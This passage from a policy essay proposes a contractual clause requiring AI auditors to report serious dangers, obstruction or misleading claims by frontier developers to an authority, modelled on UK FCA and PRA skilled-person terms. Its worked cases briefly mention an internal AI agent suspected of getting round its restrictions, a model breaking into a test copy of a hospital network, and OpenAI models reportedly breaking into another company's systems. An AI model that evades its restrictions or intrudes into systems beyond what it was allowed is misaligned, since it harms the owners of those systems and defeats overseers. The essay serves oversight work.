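- It gives the FCA the right to enforce these terms itself. The reviewer can't defend itself by pointing to an unrelated dispute, such as an unpaid bill, and an arbitration clause doesn't bind the FCA.
- It prevents the firm and the reviewer from changing or cancelling these terms without the FCA's consent.

The FCA also expects the contract to let it obtain drafts, working papers and source data on request. The firm must give the reviewer all reasonable assistance, including access to its records.

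The PRA's *Use of Skilled Persons* (2014) imposes nearly identical terms and requires the firm to send the PRA the draft contract before signing it. An official can then spot a clause that would weaken the reviewer's freedom to speak.

According to the FCA's *SUP 5.4 Appointment and reporting process*, the finished report normally reaches the regulator through the firm, which may comment on it first. This resembles the Illinois arrangement, but the PRA expects the reviewer to send each draft to the PRA and the firm at the same time, so the PRA can see what changed after the firm complained. The PRA also accepts that a reviewer may raise serious matters with it without first informing the firm.

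These terms can also apply to clients that aren't banks. The FCA's *Critical Third Parties sourcebook* (2025) requires similar terms from critical third parties, which are outside suppliers whose services are vital to the financial system. A law could require frontier developers to use such a clause without first creating a licence for them.

Until then, developers could adopt a reporting duty voluntarily, and a government could require one when buying AI systems. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators and developers to agree their terms in advance, including how to escalate a serious concern. They recommend taking it first to a senior employee responsible for safety and then to the board or a similar body. As these assessments mature, they also want concerns that the company has failed to resolve to go to a government body. This sequence suits a slow problem, but in the failed-filter case,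 each step would give more time to a developer that had already refused to act.

A contract can't bind a developer that refuses to sign it. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-meaning developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that don't take part. A contract also can't give an authority the power to shut down a model, require the authority to read a report, or stop a lawsuit by someone who never signed, such as a supplier whose secrets the report reveals.

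Enforcement is also weaker when the duty comes from a contract. A developer that benefits from its auditor's silence will not sue over it, so someone else must be able to. UK law lets the FCA enforce a contract it didn't sign, but in other countries the authority might have to become a party to the contract. The developer can also end the contract. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings. A reporting clause would have to remain binding after such an exit.

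### A model clause

The clause below adapts the section 166 terms to AI and adds danger and obstruction as triggers. "The authority" means an office that the contract names.

1. The auditor must report to the authority if it reasonably believes that (a) the developer's systems or practices may put lives or public safety in serious danger, (b) the developer may have misled the public or an authority about such a danger, or (c) the developer has failed, for five working days after a written request, to show the auditor evidence that it needs to judge (a) or (b).
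2. The auditor must write within five working days. If harm could occur before the authority has dealt with a written report, the auditor must also telephone within 24 hours. Time runs from when the lead auditor forms the belief, or would have formed it if the team had promptly passed on what it knew.
3. Within those deadlines, the auditor must give the developer up to two working days to comment before it reports, unless it doubts the managers' honesty or delay could increase the danger. A repair or later reassurance does not cancel the report, but the auditor must describe it.
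4. The report must leave out instructions that would help someone cause harm. The authority may ask for them through a secure channel.
5. The developer waives confidentiality for any report that the auditor makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, even if it proves mistaken. The developer may not screen or delay the report, or sue the auditor, end the audit or reduce access because of it.
6. The authority may enforce this clause. The clause survives the end of the contract, and the parties may not change it without the authority's consent.

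In each of the following cases, the lead auditor reports to the authority, and the events begin on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Case | What the auditor reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses to repair the failed filter | How often the filter fails, how long the engineers have known, and what the developer told the public | Telephone by Tuesday 2 March, write by Monday 8 March |
| The developer disputes a test result | The result, the developer's objection, and what further testing would settle it | Write by Monday 8 March |
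| The developer withholds records | What the auditor requested, why it needs the records, and what the developer offered instead | Write by Monday 15 March, if the records have not arrived by 8 March |

The failed filter meets both (a) and (b). The auditor has to telephone because the model is already in public use and anyone might find the wording that defeats the filter by accident. The auditor need not give the developer another chance to comment, since the developer has already refused to act and its engineers' messages contradict its public claim. The report leaves out the wording, which an official can obtain on a secure visit before deciding whether to order a repair.

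In the disputed case, an unreleased model has broken into a copy of a hospital's computer network in three of 20 attempts. The developer replies on Wednesday that the model was given a password in the test that a real attacker would have to steal. The objection is serious, but attackers do steal passwords, so the auditor still reasonably believes there may be a danger. A new test without the password won't be finished until 19 March, after the deadline, so the auditor reports on time and attaches the developer's reply. The auditor doesn't need to telephone, because nobody outside the company can use the model yet.

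If the model then fails all 20 new attempts, the auditor sends an update and the authority may well close the case. But at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 20 failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent. Under a "has concluded" threshold, the auditor would probably never have reported, and the authority would have had no say in whether that remaining risk was acceptable.

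In the third case, the auditor suspects that one of the developer's internal AI agents got round its restrictions, and asks for February's logs from the system that monitors those agents. The developer says the logs contain trade secrets and offers a summary. If the developer lets the auditor read the original logs on its premises by 8 March, it has met the request and the auditor has nothing to report. If the developer offers only the summary, the auditor must report the refusal by 15 March, without claiming that the logs reveal a danger.

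Such limits on access do occur. Charnock and colleagues note that when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in 2026, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Under the clause, an auditor in that position would have to decide whether it could judge the danger without that access. If so, it would record the missing access as a limitation in the ordinary audit report. Otherwise, it would request the access in writing, and the developer would have five working days to answer.
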